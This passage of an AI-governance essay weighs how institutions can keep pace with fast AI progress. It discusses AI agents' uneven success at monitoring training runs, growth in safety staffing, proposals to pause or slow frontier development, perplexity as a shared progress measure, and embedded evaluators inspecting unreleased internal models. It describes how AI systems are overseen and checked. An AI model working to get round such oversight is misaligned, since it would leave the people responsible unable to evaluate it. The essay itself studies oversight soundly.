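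Overseeing AI requires people to decide what to test and whether a result is reassuring. METR's results suggest a further limit on how much AI can help institutions, because AI was weak at these judgments. In OpenAI's own research, agents were similarly uneven, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code. AI may therefore help institutions most with routine supervision and least with deciding what the rules should be.

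People can also put more effort into the problem. OpenAI's documented working time on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers. At that rate it doubles about every ten months, while the time horizon doubles every four. More working time doesn't necessarily mean more protection, and AI may have made each hour more productive, but a company that keeps transferring staff to safety will soon run out of staff to transfer.

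### Slower AI

The remaining option is to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asks for "an extra year or two", with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. One argument for slowing down is that AI would advance less while institutions respond. If the time horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about fivefold instead of 23-fold while institutions took 18 months to respond.

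A one-year pause in AI progress would help even more at first. If it began at the same time as the 18-month response, AI would progress for only six months before the response took effect, and the horizon would grow about threefold. A two-year pause would let the response finish before progress resumed. But once progress resumed at its old pace, the horizon would grow 23-fold during the next 18-month response, the same as before. A single pause gives institutions time to become faster, while a permanently slower pace helps even if they don't.

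Extra time helps only if institutions use it to adapt. Postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems gave companies and regulators longer to prepare, but it also delayed the protection those rules provide. AI development can also catch up after a pause if companies keep buying chips and collecting research ideas during it.

Competition makes slowing down difficult. If one company stopped for a year while everyone else carried on, open models that started four months behind it would end up about eight months ahead. This is a good reason for Amodei to want coordination, but also to doubt that voluntary pacing would last. Christiano goes further and calls for a pause until security and alignment are much better, which would need agreement from companies with little reason to trust one another.

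Coordination also needs a measure of progress that companies can agree on. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but points out that scores are hard to compare between companies that prepare text differently, and that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a large body of text.

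The second problem would have mattered a great deal in the past, because a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz notes that the company's perplexity figures hardly changed between those two models, almost three years apart. Over the same period, its scores on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153, mostly through improvements in later training.

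Any limit would also have to cover companies' unreleased internal models, because most of the acceleration at Anthropic shows up in those models. Outsiders can check them only with access. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. Under the arrangement for METR's November report, Anthropic could still decide which non-public evidence everyone else could see.
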